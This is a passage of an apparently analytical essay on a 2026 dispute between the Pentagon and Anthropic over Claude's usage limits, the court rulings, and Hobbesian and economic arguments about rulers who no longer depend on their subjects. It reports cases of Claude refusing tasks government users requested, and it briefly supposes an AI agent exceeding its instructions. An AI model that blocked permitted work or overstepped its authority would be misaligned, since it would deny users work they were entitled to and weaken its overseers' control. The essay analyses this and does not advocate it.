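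At 3:47 p.m. on the 27th, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave departments that relied on it six months. He threatened civil and criminal consequences if the company did not help with the transition. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply chain designation and told everyone who did business with the military to end all commercial dealings with Anthropic. He accused the company of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military".

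Hegseth's complaint could have come from a supporter of absorption, but he and Trump did not act as such a supporter would predict. They stopped using Claude when they could have tried to take it over. They could do without Claude because other firms sold comparable models. The dispute therefore doesn't show what a state does when the firm that refuses has no competitor.

The liberal prediction about punishment was much more accurate. The prediction about surveillance is harder to judge. The department would not agree to give up the option of watching Americans in bulk, but that does not prove it planned to do so, since any ministry has an ordinary reason to dislike terms that let a supplier question its orders.

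### The terms OpenAI accepted

That evening Sam Altman announced that OpenAI had agreed to supply models for the department's classified network. He said the agreement included human responsibility for the use of force and a ban on domestic mass surveillance, and he asked the department to offer the same terms to every company. The contract language OpenAI then published permits use for all lawful purposes, but bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. Critics thought the surveillance terms were too weak, and in early March OpenAI announced additional wording against deliberately using its models for domestic surveillance of Americans.

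The department would have had little reason to sign this agreement if it had objected to the two limits themselves. OpenAI's limits mostly follow existing law and policy, so the department could loosen the one on weapons by changing its own policy, whereas Anthropic's limits would have held whatever the policy was. The government seems to have cared less about what its suppliers prohibited than about who would decide when a prohibition applied, the question Luckey raised about contract terms.

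In a memo to his staff that the press obtained, Amodei called the technical safeguards in OpenAI's deal "safety theater". He was a competitor who had just lost a customer, so his opinion is weak evidence about OpenAI's contract. OpenAI said it would keep control of those safeguards, and if they work, it has kept a small veto of its own.

The agreement supports the middle position. The government got most of the command it wanted within hours, by contract, because a private company was willing to sell.

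### What the legal powers permit

The Defense Production Act of 1950 would have been the most forceful of the powers Hegseth mentioned. A company that receives a defence order under the Act must fill it before other customers' orders, and a manager who wilfully refuses can go to prison for up to a year.

The Act may not have given Hegseth what he wanted. The regulations generally let a supplier refuse an order if the buyer won't meet its regular terms of sale, or if the order is for something it doesn't supply, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. Anthropic could have argued that it had never sold Claude without the two limits. The government could have answered that the limits were only contract terms, so it was asking for the same model with fewer conditions. Hegseth never issued the order, so no court had to decide between these arguments.

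He used two procurement laws instead. The older one, section 3252 of title 10, dates from 2010, when Congress worried that foreign components had left military networks open to attack. It lets the secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems to reduce the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or otherwise subvert those systems. He must first decide in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and tell congressional committees which measures he considered.

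The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 gives a similar power in broader terms. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* notes that it covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation. Hegseth made his formal determination on 3 March. He also found that an urgent security interest required immediate action. The department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

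Neither procurement law lets the government take a company's product or make the company change it. Both let the government stop buying the product and stop its contractors from using it in government work. So the designation made refusing more damaging for Anthropic but did not subordinate the company, which remained free to refuse.

Hegseth's wider order that military contractors end all dealings with Anthropic had no legal basis, as Thompson had suspected and the government's lawyers later conceded. Hegseth could still have enforced it informally by declining to renew contracts with firms that disobeyed. Over a hundred of Anthropic's business customers contacted the company in alarm, and it estimated that the measures together could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026.

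On 24 February Hegseth had threatened either to compel Anthropic to cooperate because it was essential to national security, or to exclude it as a security risk. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the case in California, thought the threat to compel Anthropic undermined the case for excluding it. Hobbes might have disagreed, because he feared over-popular subjects, who are dangerous for the same reason they are useful. But Hegseth needed to show a risk of sabotage or manipulation, and a supplier's importance is not evidence of either.

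### Two courts

Anthropic sued on 9 March in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California and in the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit), because different courts hear challenges under the two laws. On 26 March, Judge Lin of the California court suspended the president's order and both of Hegseth's. Her *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* describes a dispute over whether the department or the company decides which uses of Claude are safe. She did not settle that question, since she left the department free to buy from whomever it liked.

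In her final ruling, on 27 August, she found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for speaking in public. The evidence she relied on is quite strong. Trump and Hegseth announced their decision on a Friday, but the government's whole rationale was a four-page memo dated the following Monday, by Emil Michael, an under secretary at the department. Michael cited Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason the risk had grown. He had also been the department's negotiator with Anthropic, and on 4 March, two days after calling the company an unacceptable threat, he emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

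At the hearing, Judge Lin asked the government's lawyer whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment. The lawyer would not say yes or no, which gave liberals a clear example of what they fear from a state that commands AI firms.

Government lawyers argued that the department was only choosing a supplier. American courts give the government more latitude to restrict speech as an employer or a customer than as a ruler. Judge Lin decided that this latitude did not apply because blacklisting a company as an example to others used "sovereign power, not contractual power". Hobbes would have found it strange that the government faced stricter limits as a sovereign than as a buyer, because he thought a sovereign should be most free when it acts as one.

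The judges in Washington deferred more to the government. On 8 April they refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law. They weighed the "relatively contained" financial harm to one company against having judges manage military AI purchases during an active conflict, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September they upheld the designation by two votes to one.

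Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, thought the department had good reason to worry about how Claude would behave. Anthropic had trained restrictions into Claude, and some had stopped it from doing tasks government users requested. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes his concern that a critical defence system might "fail to engage". He also rejected the claim of retaliation because he thought the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the department considered essential.

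The two courts saw the company's technical power differently. Judge Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot see, alter or shut down a Claude model once it is running on the department's systems, and that the department tests each new model before using it. Michael had warned in a memo that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation, but the government later abandoned that claim. Claude Gov was therefore much more like the delivered rifle than the hosted service, and the argument that a firm shares in command because it can withdraw its system does not apply to it.

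But training gives the company influence before delivery. If Anthropic teaches a model to refuse certain orders, the model will still refuse them after the company can no longer change it. Judge Katsas was right that this matters to an army, whatever the company's motives, but his evidence was weaker than his reasoning. The refusals in Judge Lin's record involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic helped fix the problem. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law firm's analysis, also notes that Anthropic had resolved the refusals the majority cited.

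The department's one better piece of evidence was Michael's account of a December 2025 meeting. He said Anthropic's leaders told him the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. Anthropic presumably meant the exception as a concession, but an officer would understandably dislike it, because a commander who needs a supplier's permission during an attack does not have full command. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute (2026) argues more generally, in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, that a supplier of critical AI creates uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses.

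Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress meant to stop sabotage by foreign adversaries, not to cover an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor must accept the secretary's demands or risk being labeled a security threat. Her worry seems justified, because that reading could apply to any AI company, including OpenAI, when a secretary decides that a model's refusal matters.

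On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreigners into one that covers every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). On 10 November, a think tank aligned with Trump opposed the request, citing the company's own warnings about the dangers of frontier AI (Foretek, 2026, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*). The think tank's position is close to Thompson's argument that a firm which compares its product to a weapon should expect the state to treat it as one.

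The government filed its own opposition on 18 November. Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed three major pro-executive panel rulings since 2018. The court had not announced a decision by then.

For now, the department may keep Claude out of its systems and out of contractors' work for it, but it may not use the 2010 law or stop those contractors from doing other business with Anthropic. The result partly resembles Hobbes's distinction between the mint and the militia, because the courts protected the company's commerce and let the armed forces choose their own tools. It is also partly an accident of wording, since one law mentions an adversary and the other mentions any person.

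### Dealing with Anthropic anyway

While the lawsuits continued, parts of the government wanted Anthropic's newest model. On 7 April the company announced a programme to find and fix security flaws with its Mythos model. It had briefed senior officials at several agencies before releasing Mythos outside the company, and it later gave government partners access. On 17 April Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together. News reports cited in the August ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California indicate that the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications and belongs to the Department of War, began using Mythos around this time.

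These events make it hard to speak of what "the state" wanted. The president had said in February that the government neither needed nor wanted Anthropic's technology, but within two months his staff were discussing how to use it. Michael was negotiating with the company in the same week that he wrote the case against it. Some of the hostility clearly came from particular officials, and their successors may not share it. Yet agencies with no military role, such as the Office of Personnel Management, cut off Claude within hours of the president's post, which shows that a state can act quickly on one man's anger even when many of its officials have no quarrel with the target.

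The cooperation over Mythos supports the middle position, or something milder, because officials got access to a powerful model by asking for it, without needing to own or command the company.

In June, the US government imposed export controls on Anthropic's models. Fable 5, which the company had introduced that month, was also suspended. These are better treated as two events, though both belong to the same dispute over who may use the models. Export-control law allows the Commerce Department to require a licence before a company sends controlled technology abroad. The law can also treat giving the technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. A company that cannot quickly tell which of its users and staff are foreigners might have to withdraw a model from everyone to comply.

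If the controls forced Anthropic to suspend Fable 5, they are the year's best evidence for the middle position, because the government would have taken a private company's product off the market without owning any of the company. If Anthropic suspended it for its own reasons, the controls are less surprising, since the United States already restricts the sale of AI chips abroad. In either case, such controls are closer to subordination than the February designation was, because a designation leaves a company free to sell to everyone else, while a licence requirement can stop it from selling to willing customers.

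### A promise and a task force

By September the administration was asking AI companies for much less than the Pentagon had demanded. On the 29th, four days after the D.C. Circuit's ruling, Trump hosted the heads of the leading companies at the White House, where they signed a voluntary accord to police themselves. Anthropic and OpenAI both signed. It covers internal controls and outside review, but courts cannot enforce it. Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026).

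The accord fits none of the three expectations well. Hobbes would have seen it as a covenant with no power to enforce it, and a government eager to command AI firms would have asked for more than a promise. The accord could still matter if the companies believe that a president who blacklisted one of them might do it again. Anthropic had particular reason to sign, whatever it thought of the text. But that kind of fear affects how a company deals with the president, and gives nobody a reliable way to find out whether its models are safe.

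On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", a committee led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It reports to the president and his chief of staff, and its members include Emil Michael and the head of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law, according to Republic World's *After White House Meet With AI CEOs, Trump Taps Jay Clayton*. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members.

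The force had 120 days to write a report on the risks and opportunities of AI, so it was due around the beginning of February 2027. Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* reports that the force's charter includes strengthening the federal response to AI incidents "under existing authorities", so Clayton received no new power over any company. He also appeared not to want any, as Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that he had rejected a pause in an interview a few days earlier and thought existing consumer-protection and product-liability laws could deal with harms from AI.

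Clayton compared his approach to the early days of aviation, when, he said, the government promoted both flying and safety. That history is less reassuring than he intended, because Congress removed the Federal Aviation Administration's duty to promote the industry in 1996, after a crash in Florida killed 110 people. The agency had combined the two duties for decades, much as the Atomic Energy Commission did.

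A committee that coordinates departments and cannot give firms orders is at most a step towards the middle position. A liberal would be more concerned about who sits on it. An intelligence chief leads it, and Michael, who negotiated with Anthropic and wrote the case against it, now also belongs to the body that advises the president on the whole industry. The department's regulations had assigned the risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence, not to Michael. Locke objected to rulers judging their own cases, and this is a small, bureaucratic example of the same problem.

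### Whether the courts and Congress acted as checks

The courts did restrain the executive. Judge Lin's injunction stopped the order to boycott Anthropic within a month. The government appealed but did not ask for an emergency stay, so the president's announced policy was not in force for most of the year. As in the steel case, officials obeyed the court, and there was no confrontation.

That comparison is limited because Judge Lin rejected the separation-of-powers argument on which the steel case rested. Anthropic argued that the president had no authority to order every agency to stop using its products, but she found that the company had not shown that he clearly exceeded his powers. She instead protected Anthropic's rights to speak and to have a hearing. Under her ruling, a company that refused an order privately and received a proper hearing before its exclusion would have had a much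 weaker case.

Hobbes would see a divided sovereign in this. Two courts disagreed about whether the same announcement was retaliation, and the dispute was still unresolved nine months later. Contractors were uncertain too, and National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advised them to keep treating the exclusion as binding despite the ruling in California. If the country had urgently needed to use Claude or to get rid of it, nine months might have been far too long.

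But the courts never left the department without tools for its work. It could buy from OpenAI throughout, and neither court ordered it to use Claude. The delay cost money and caused confusion, which is far less serious than the civil war that Hobbes expected from divided powers. The D.C. Circuit's reluctance to interfere during a conflict suggests that American judges hold back in the matters where Hobbes thought division most dangerous. Their restraint makes the arrangement more stable, but it gives people less protection when the executive says that security is at stake.

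Congress did much less. Hegseth sent its committees six identical letters about his use of the 2010 law, without the explanation of less intrusive measures that the law requires. Judge Lin noted that Congress did not ask for more information. The letters were supposed to let legislators question a secretary who misused the power. Instead, a company challenged Hegseth in court, which a smaller company might not have been able to afford.

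Congress nevertheless strongly influenced the outcome through the wording of laws it had passed years earlier. Hegseth lost where Congress had written "an adversary" but won where it had written "any person". Unless the full court or the Supreme Court reverses the ruling he won, a later secretary of either party can use the same reading against any American supplier whose restrictions get in the way. Liberals should probably worry more about this ruling than about the posts of 27 February, because a new administration can drop the grudge behind those posts but will be tempted to keep the power the ruling gives it.

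By late November Congress had passed no law on who sets the limits on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons, the question that started the dispute. A Senate bill would make large suppliers of AI to the Pentagon report incidents, but it would not settle that question. Congress could forbid those uses itself. Anthropic's two limits would then be law, and the department has always said it would respect legal limits. Congress could also require companies to supply models without those limits. In either case, the decision would come from Congress, which has a much better claim to speak for the commonwealth than a department negotiating a contract.

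## Whether a sovereign with AI still needs its subjects

When President Trump told the US government to stop using Claude in February 2026, officials in many agencies had to carry out the order, and they later obeyed the judge who suspended it. Hobbes thinks people can live with absolute power partly because every ruler depends on others in ways like this. Five of his reasons are scattered through *Leviathan* and *Behemoth*, his later history of the English Civil War.

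The sovereign's reasons to treat its subjects well matter because Hobbes gives subjects little other protection. In chapter 21 of *Leviathan*, he lets a subject sue the sovereign over what an existing law requires, but the subject has no case when the sovereign relies on its power instead of that law. If AI allowed a sovereign to do without its subjects, it would still have every right Hobbes gives it, but it would lose most of its motives for using those rights well.

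### Hobbes's reasons for trusting a ruler

In chapter 19 of *Leviathan. The Second Part*, Hobbes argues that a monarch's private interest coincides with the public's, because his riches, power and honour "arise only from the riches, strength, and reputation of his subjects". A king with poor or divided subjects cannot fight off an enemy. Hobbes makes the same point in chapter 30: "It is a weak sovereign that has weak subjects". He uses the argument to recommend kings over assemblies, because a corrupt member of an assembly may make more money from treachery or a civil war than from general prosperity. But if machines under the king's control produced most of the country's wealth and did most of its fighting, his fortune would no longer depend on the public's, and he would be in the same position as the corrupt assembly member.

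Hobbes also thinks the sovereign should provide by law for people who lose the ability to earn a living through "accident inevitable", instead of leaving them to private charity (Chapter 30). The able-bodied must work, and the state should encourage trades that employ them. If there are still too many of them, Hobbes would send them to settle thinly populated countries. A worker displaced by AI fits neither group well, since she is able-bodied but nobody wants to hire her. Hobbes's rule about accidents could be stretched to cover her. But the sovereign answers only to God for whether he follows it, so in practice she would depend on him having his own reason to feed her.

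Hobbes also writes in *Behemoth* that the power of the mighty "hath no foundation but in the opinion and belief of the people". A king can punish a disobedient regiment only if other regiments obey him. In chapter 30 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes says that a general has to be popular, because soldiers who do not love him will not fear him properly either. The commander of a drone army would not need the loyalty of soldiers, but he would still need the loyalty of the engineers who maintain and update the drones. AI would therefore reduce the number of people whose opinion matters, but not to zero. That might even make the commander less secure, since thirty engineers can conspire more easily than an army, and a small group could use the machines to stage a coup.

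Hobbes argues in chapter 14 that no covenant can remove a subject's right to defend his own body. In chapter 21, he concludes that a man may resist execution even if the sovereign has justly condemned him, and that he need not confess to a crime without an assurance of pardon. His submission to the sovereign does not by itself oblige him to kill himself or anyone else on command, but he may not refuse if refusing would defeat the purpose for which people set up the sovereign. A soldier who refuses to fire on a peaceful crowd could plausibly defend his refusal on Hobbesian grounds.

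AI leaves the subject's right to refuse some commands intact but makes it much less useful. Hobbes lets a soldier decline to fight if he provides "a sufficient soldier in his place". If a machine can be that soldier, everyone may refuse to fight, because the commonwealth loses nothing by it. For the same reason, nobody's refusal can stop a war or a massacre. A suspect's silence under questioning also protects him less if the police can infer the answers from commercial data.

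Bad rulers also have to fear revolt. In chapter 31, Hobbes lists what he calls natural punishments, the harms that follow from bad conduct without any judge. Intemperance brings disease, and the "negligent government of princes" brings rebellion. The next item is that rebellion brings slaughter, so he is not excusing the rebels, but he expects a prudent king to take the warning. In chapter 30 he writes that great men who go unpunished become insolent, and that people come to hate them and try to pull them down even if it ruins the commonwealth. The Romans drove out their king Tarquin because of what one of his sons had done. A ruler whose surveillance found every conspiracy early would not have to restrain his sons. Even imperfect surveillance could be enough, because people rarely join a revolt if they expect no one else to join.

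The last reason is the rough equality Hobbes describes in chapter 13, which leaves a king as exposed to plots as anyone else. A ruler with AI can still be killed in his sleep or poisoned by his cook. But conspirators have to communicate, which AI can monitor, and a dictator who trusts nobody could replace his bodyguards with machines. AI may instead help the plotters. Cheap drones already let small forces damage much stronger ones, and models that help with hacking or weapons could make a weak person more dangerous than Hobbes imagined. So rough equality would fail if the ruler kept the best models for himself, and it might increase if everyone had them. Hobbes would not find that increase comforting, since he thought such equality led to war.

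In chapter 31 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes argues that God's authority over human beings rests on power and needs no covenant. He adds in passing that if any man had had "power irresistible", there would have been no reason for him not to rule everyone "according to his own discretion". On his account, people set up a sovereign by agreement only because nobody could master them all by force. It seems to follow that a ruler whom AI had made invincible would not need anyone's consent.

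A ruler whom a rival state could defeat, or whose own engineers could betray him, would not have "irresistible" power. But the passage is still a problem for anyone who uses Hobbes to argue that the sovereign must command AI. Hobbes's theory gives people good reasons to obey a ruler who depends on them. If the ruler stops depending on them, he keeps his rights under the theory and may have a stronger claim to rule than he had before.

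### What a self-interested ruler would spend

Hobbes claims that a ruler gains from his subjects' prosperity, but he does not say how much the ruler would spend to get it. The economist Mancur Olson found a way to work this out in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993). He compares roving bandits, who rob people and move on, with a "stationary bandit", who settles in one place, keeps other thieves out and turns his own theft into a tax. People produce more when they can expect to keep part of the harvest, so the stationary bandit takes only a share. He also pays for peace and other public goods, because he gets a share of whatever they add to output. A ruler who expects to lose power soon has no such interest and seizes what he can.

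McGuire and Olson (1996) turned this into a mathematical model in *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule*. The example below is loosely based on that model and uses invented numbers.

Suppose a ruler takes a share *t* of everything his country produces and cares only about his own income. He spends an amount *G* on the people, for instance on schools, clinics and roads. If everybody had work, the population would produce *f(G)*, which rises with *G*, though each extra dollar adds less than the one before. Machines have displaced some of that work, and *h* is the part that remains. Machines also produce an amount *M* of their own. The ruler's income after spending is then

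*t* × (*M* + *h* × *f(G)*) − *G*

He goes on spending as long as another dollar brings him more than a dollar back, so he stops when

*t* × *h* × *f′(G)* = 1

where *f′(G)* is what one more dollar of spending would add to the output of a fully employed population.

Suppose the ruler takes 40 per cent of output, and *h* is the share of human work that machines have not displaced. If they have displaced none, *h* is 1, and the last dollar he spends must raise output by $2.50 for him to get it back. If they have displaced nine-tenths, *h* is 0.1, and that dollar must add $25 to what a fully employed population would produce, because only $2.50 of the $25 becomes actual output. A reading programme that would add $10 at full employment for each dollar spent returns him $4 in the first case but only 40 cents in the second, so he would lose money on it.

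How far his spending falls depends on how quickly the benefits run out. If *f(G)* is 100 times the square root of *G*, with everything in billions of dollars, the results are:

| Human work remaining (*h*) | Yield the last dollar must have | Spending on the people | Ruler's tax from human work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2.50 | $400 billion | $800 billion |
| 0.5 | $5 | $100 billion | $200 billion |
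| 0.1 | $25 | $4 billion | $8 billion |

The point at which the ruler stops spending on his subjects does not depend on machine output *M*. Suppose machines add $5 trillion to the economy without displacing anyone. The ruler collects another $2 trillion but still spends $400 billion on the people, because another dollar of schooling earns him the same as before. By this reasoning, a ruler can become enormously rich from AI and keep the same interest in his subjects, but he loses that interest when machines replace them in productive work.

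The model leaves out several reasons a ruler might still spend money on his subjects. Some spending, such as on power stations and courts that enforce contracts, serves both people and machines, so he would keep paying for it. He might also spend out of generosity or fear. Olson's ruler treats people better when he expects to stay in power for a long time, so AI that protected him from plots would make him a better ruler as long as his subjects were productive. Once they were not, the same protection would let him neglect them for longer.

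### States that live on something else

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, apply similar reasoning to soldiers and officials as well as taxpayers. They think states serve people tolerably well both because citizens can vote and protest and because states cannot function without citizens' work, taxes and military service. This dependence may matter more than the votes, although it is easy to overlook because no state has ever been without it. Governments that needed educated workers and willing soldiers built schools and extended political rights. In South Korea and Taiwan, autocrats who invested in education helped bring about democracy about two generations later.

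AI could weaken the state's dependence on its subjects. The state would collect more of its revenue from AI profits and less from wages. Machines would replace some of its police and soldiers. AI systems would draft and interpret laws, perhaps in such detail that citizens could no longer follow them. This could happen without anyone planning it. A ministry might automate its work because machines are cheaper, because officials sometimes take bribes or form factions, or because a rival country has already done it. Elections might continue but matter less and less. Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome, in which people live comfortably but cannot influence their government, and a more severe one, in which they could lose even their basic freedom.

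The argument is more convincing about the direction of change than about how far it will go. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), which criticises the mechanisms in this paper and a similar one, notes that such accounts assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stopped halfway, a state that had automated half its work would depend heavily on the people who did the other half, and they might bargain harder than before. For example, if computers ran a port but forty crane mechanics kept it open, the mechanics would be in a strong position to bargain.

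A related argument compares AI with oil. The "resource curse" is the supposed tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to be badly governed, because their rulers can live on the resource and ignore the people. The "intelligence curse" is the corresponding prediction that governments and companies living on AI revenue will stop investing in people. Parents may always prefer a human teacher, for example, but a government that gains nothing from educated workers has little reason to pay for the school. Proponents expect the intelligence curse to be worse, because oil runs out and extracting it takes workers. They suggest watching where the state's money comes from. Corporate taxes provided 11.5 per cent of government revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, while oil provides about 30 per cent in Norway and 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia.

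Scholars dispute whether oil has this effect. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, objected that earlier researchers had compared different countries over fairly short periods, and so might have attributed to oil an effect of other differences between those countries. For instance, a state that was already weak and undemocratic might have relied on oil because it had little other income. They assembled data going back to 1800, controlled for lasting differences between countries, and found no general tendency for resources to keep dictators in power.

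Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and agreed with this finding only for the years up to the 1970s. For most of that period there was little oil to study. No country produced $100 worth per person in a year before 1918, and only four did in 1949, compared with 49 in 2006. Between 1940 and 1980, oil producers became democracies at almost the same rate as other countries. After 1980, other countries became democracies at more than twice the rate of oil producers, and at five times the rate of countries with at least $500 of oil per person.

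Andersen and Ross think that nationalisation explains the change. A handful of foreign companies took most of the profit from oil in poorer countries until governments seized the industry in the 1970s and kept the money. This suggests that oil began to protect dictators when the state captured the profits, which is a problem for supporters of absorption. A state could also raise money by taxing private AI firms heavily, so leaving them private would not remove the danger. But ownership would give a ruler the money more directly, along with jobs to hand out.

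The result concerns dictatorships that fail to become democracies, and is much weaker evidence about whether a democracy that grows rich from AI will become a dictatorship. Norway was a stable democracy with competent officials before it found oil, and it has remained one. Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti found in 2019 that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those that were already fairly democratic did not.

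Oil is also an imperfect test of the Olson example, because it brings in revenue without displacing many workers. In the model, such revenue should not change what a ruler spends on his people. The evidence since 1980 suggests that it can change politics anyway, probably because a ruler with plenty of money can buy support and does not have to make concessions to taxpayers. The model therefore understates the danger of revenue from machines.

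The Gulf states come closer to not needing their citizens' work. About nine in ten residents of Qatar are foreigners, who do nearly all the private-sector work, while most citizens with jobs work for the state. The government supports its citizens generously and gives far fewer rights to the foreigners on whom the economy depends. Slave-owners also depended on the people they enslaved. So a ruler who needs people's work will not necessarily treat them well, and he may treat people well even if he could do without their work.

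Fear of revolt may explain part of the generosity. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both countries had resource income of a little over $8,000 per person a year between 1995 and 2014, and each had a single autocrat for decades. Between 1971 and 2010, child deaths per 1,000 births fell from 159 to 9 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Eibl and Hertog argue that oil-rich rulers build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt, and Oman's sultan came to power during an insurgency. If they are right, the threat of revolt protected Omanis most, and oil wealth did not remove it. AI might remove it, if it can predict and prevent unrest.

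### Rivals, voters and the people still at work

Competition between states gives a ruler a reason to keep his people strong even if they cannot threaten him. Hobbes relies on this when he says that a king with weak subjects cannot be secure. Mass armies also helped to win people the vote. In 1918, Britain gave it to nearly all men over 21, and to men as young as 19 who had served in the war. But competition rewards whatever wins wars, and if that becomes drones and data centres, a frightened government will move money to them from schools. Kulveit and colleagues count rivalry among the main pressures to automate.

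Governments also compete for investment. In an essay for the Foundation for American Innovation, Samuel Hammond writes that institutions that attract productive capital and labour tend to thrive, while bondholders punish grossly inefficient governments. AI would weaken the competition for labour but not for capital. An investor may care a great deal about honest courts but very little about whether the local population can read. A ruler with foreign rivals would still have one reason to avoid making his subjects desperate, since they might help an invader, but he could also deal with that danger by watching them.

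Elections are a better reply because people keep their votes even when they are no longer economically useful. Retired people produce little, yet democracies spend large sums on their pensions and health care, partly because they vote. McGuire and Olson also show that a majority which earns its living in the market will redistribute less to itself than an autocrat would take for himself, since high taxes reduce its own earnings. If AI put most people out of work, the majority would lose that reason for restraint and might vote to take a very large share of machine income. People without jobs could therefore live well under a working democracy, but the machines' owners would have a strong motive to undermine it.

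For Hobbes, the sovereign in a democracy is the assembly of the people, so it can hardly stop needing its subjects, who are the same people. But somebody has to act for the assembly between meetings. In chapter 19, Hobbes describes a king elected for a limited time as only a minister of those who can choose his successor, and an American president would presumably be a minister too. AI might allow the minister to do without the people who appointed him. Hobbes gives a reason for concern when he says that assemblies that handed all their power to a temporary dictator in an emergency lost it more often than infant kings lost theirs to guardians.

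The strongest reply at present is that governments still depend on enormous numbers of people. Kulveit and colleagues report that labour's share of US output has stayed at around 60 per cent for over a century. In 2024 income and payroll taxes brought in more than four-fifths of the US government's revenue, while the corporate income tax brought in about a tenth. The American armed forces have about 1.3 million people on active duty. Any president who tried to rule without the public's cooperation would quickly run out of money and soldiers. This is a good reason to think the danger is not immediate, but AI companies are working to end that dependence, and the argument weakens each time they succeed.

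### What would settle the question

The most useful figure would be *h*, the part of human work that machines have not displaced, but nobody can read it directly from national accounts. Labour's share of output could fall because people had lost their work, or because machines had added a lot of output beside them. In the Olson example, only the first gives a ruler a reason to neglect people. Economists would have to look at employment, absolute wages and how much output still stops when people stop working. Strikes offer a test of the last of these. If a dockers' strike once closed a port for a month and a later one only delayed a few ships, the dockers have lost most of their bargaining power, even if they still have jobs.

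Government finance is easier to measure. A treasury could publish how much of its revenue depends on people's wages and spending, and how much comes from AI firms in taxes, dividends and fees. If the share that depends on wages and spending fell from four-fifths to a half, that would be a warning even if every public service were still improving.

Force would be the hardest to measure, because governments keep the details secret. The relevant number is how many people would have to cooperate for the state to arrest 10,000 opponents in a week or hold a city that did not want to obey. A legislature could ask its armed forces and police to estimate this number every year and identify which of those people could stop the operation by refusing. If the number fell from tens of thousands to a few hundred, Hobbes's argument from opinion would lose most of its value, whatever happened to wages.

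Researchers could then examine whether governments that depend less on people treat them worse, for example by cutting schools and clinics or postponing elections. They would need to compare heavily automated countries with similar ones that had automated less, since Andersen and Ross showed that studying only countries with oil is misleading. They might also have to wait, because political effects can appear long after the technology. Someone who studied the question in 1975, with more than a century of data, would have found no evidence that oil harmed democracy. Falling figures for revenue and cooperation would therefore be a reason to act before anyone could prove that rulers were behaving differently.

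## Who commands when AI does the state's work

A state that needed only a few hundred people to run its police and army would depend heavily on its machines following orders. A government can acquire such machines by buying the firm that makes them, but owning them does not guarantee that they will obey.

### Owners, authors and actors

In chapter 16 of *Leviathan*, *Of Persons, Authors, and Things Personated*, Hobbes explains how one party can act in another's name. *Hobbes on Persons, Authors and Representatives* (2007) points out that his earlier political works contain nothing like this chapter. Hobbes calls the person who speaks or acts the actor, and the person who owns those words and actions the author. If a lawyer signs a lease for a client, the lawyer is the actor and the client, as the author, must pay the rent. But the actor has only as much authority as the author gave him. If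 the lawyer also rents a second house without the client's permission, the client owes nothing, and the lawyer is the author of that lease.

Hobbes compares the author of an action to the owner of goods. He calls the right to possess a thing dominion, and the right to do an act authority. A government that buys an AI firm gains dominion over its models and can then authorise them to act. But authorising a model to guard a border does not ensure that it will.

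Hobbes thinks a person can represent almost anything. An overseer can act for a bridge, and a guardian for a child or a madman. But a bridge cannot authorise its overseer, so his authority has to come from whoever owns or governs the bridge. The heathen gods could not authorise anyone either, because "an idol is nothing", so the state appointed the officers through whom they held property.

Hobbes does not discuss a thing that acts for a person, presumably because nothing in his time could. An AI agent can, and the obvious way to extend his theory is to treat the agent as an actor with a human author. If a ministry tells its agent to order fuel, the ministry owes the supplier the money. The theory is harder to apply when the agent goes beyond its instructions. A lawyer who does so becomes the author of his own unauthorised act, but a thing cannot be an author, so on Hobbes's account the agent's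 act would have no author. A legislature could make the owner pay for the damage, as the law often does when a dog bites someone. That would compensate the victim, but it would not mean that the owner was in command of the agent when it acted.

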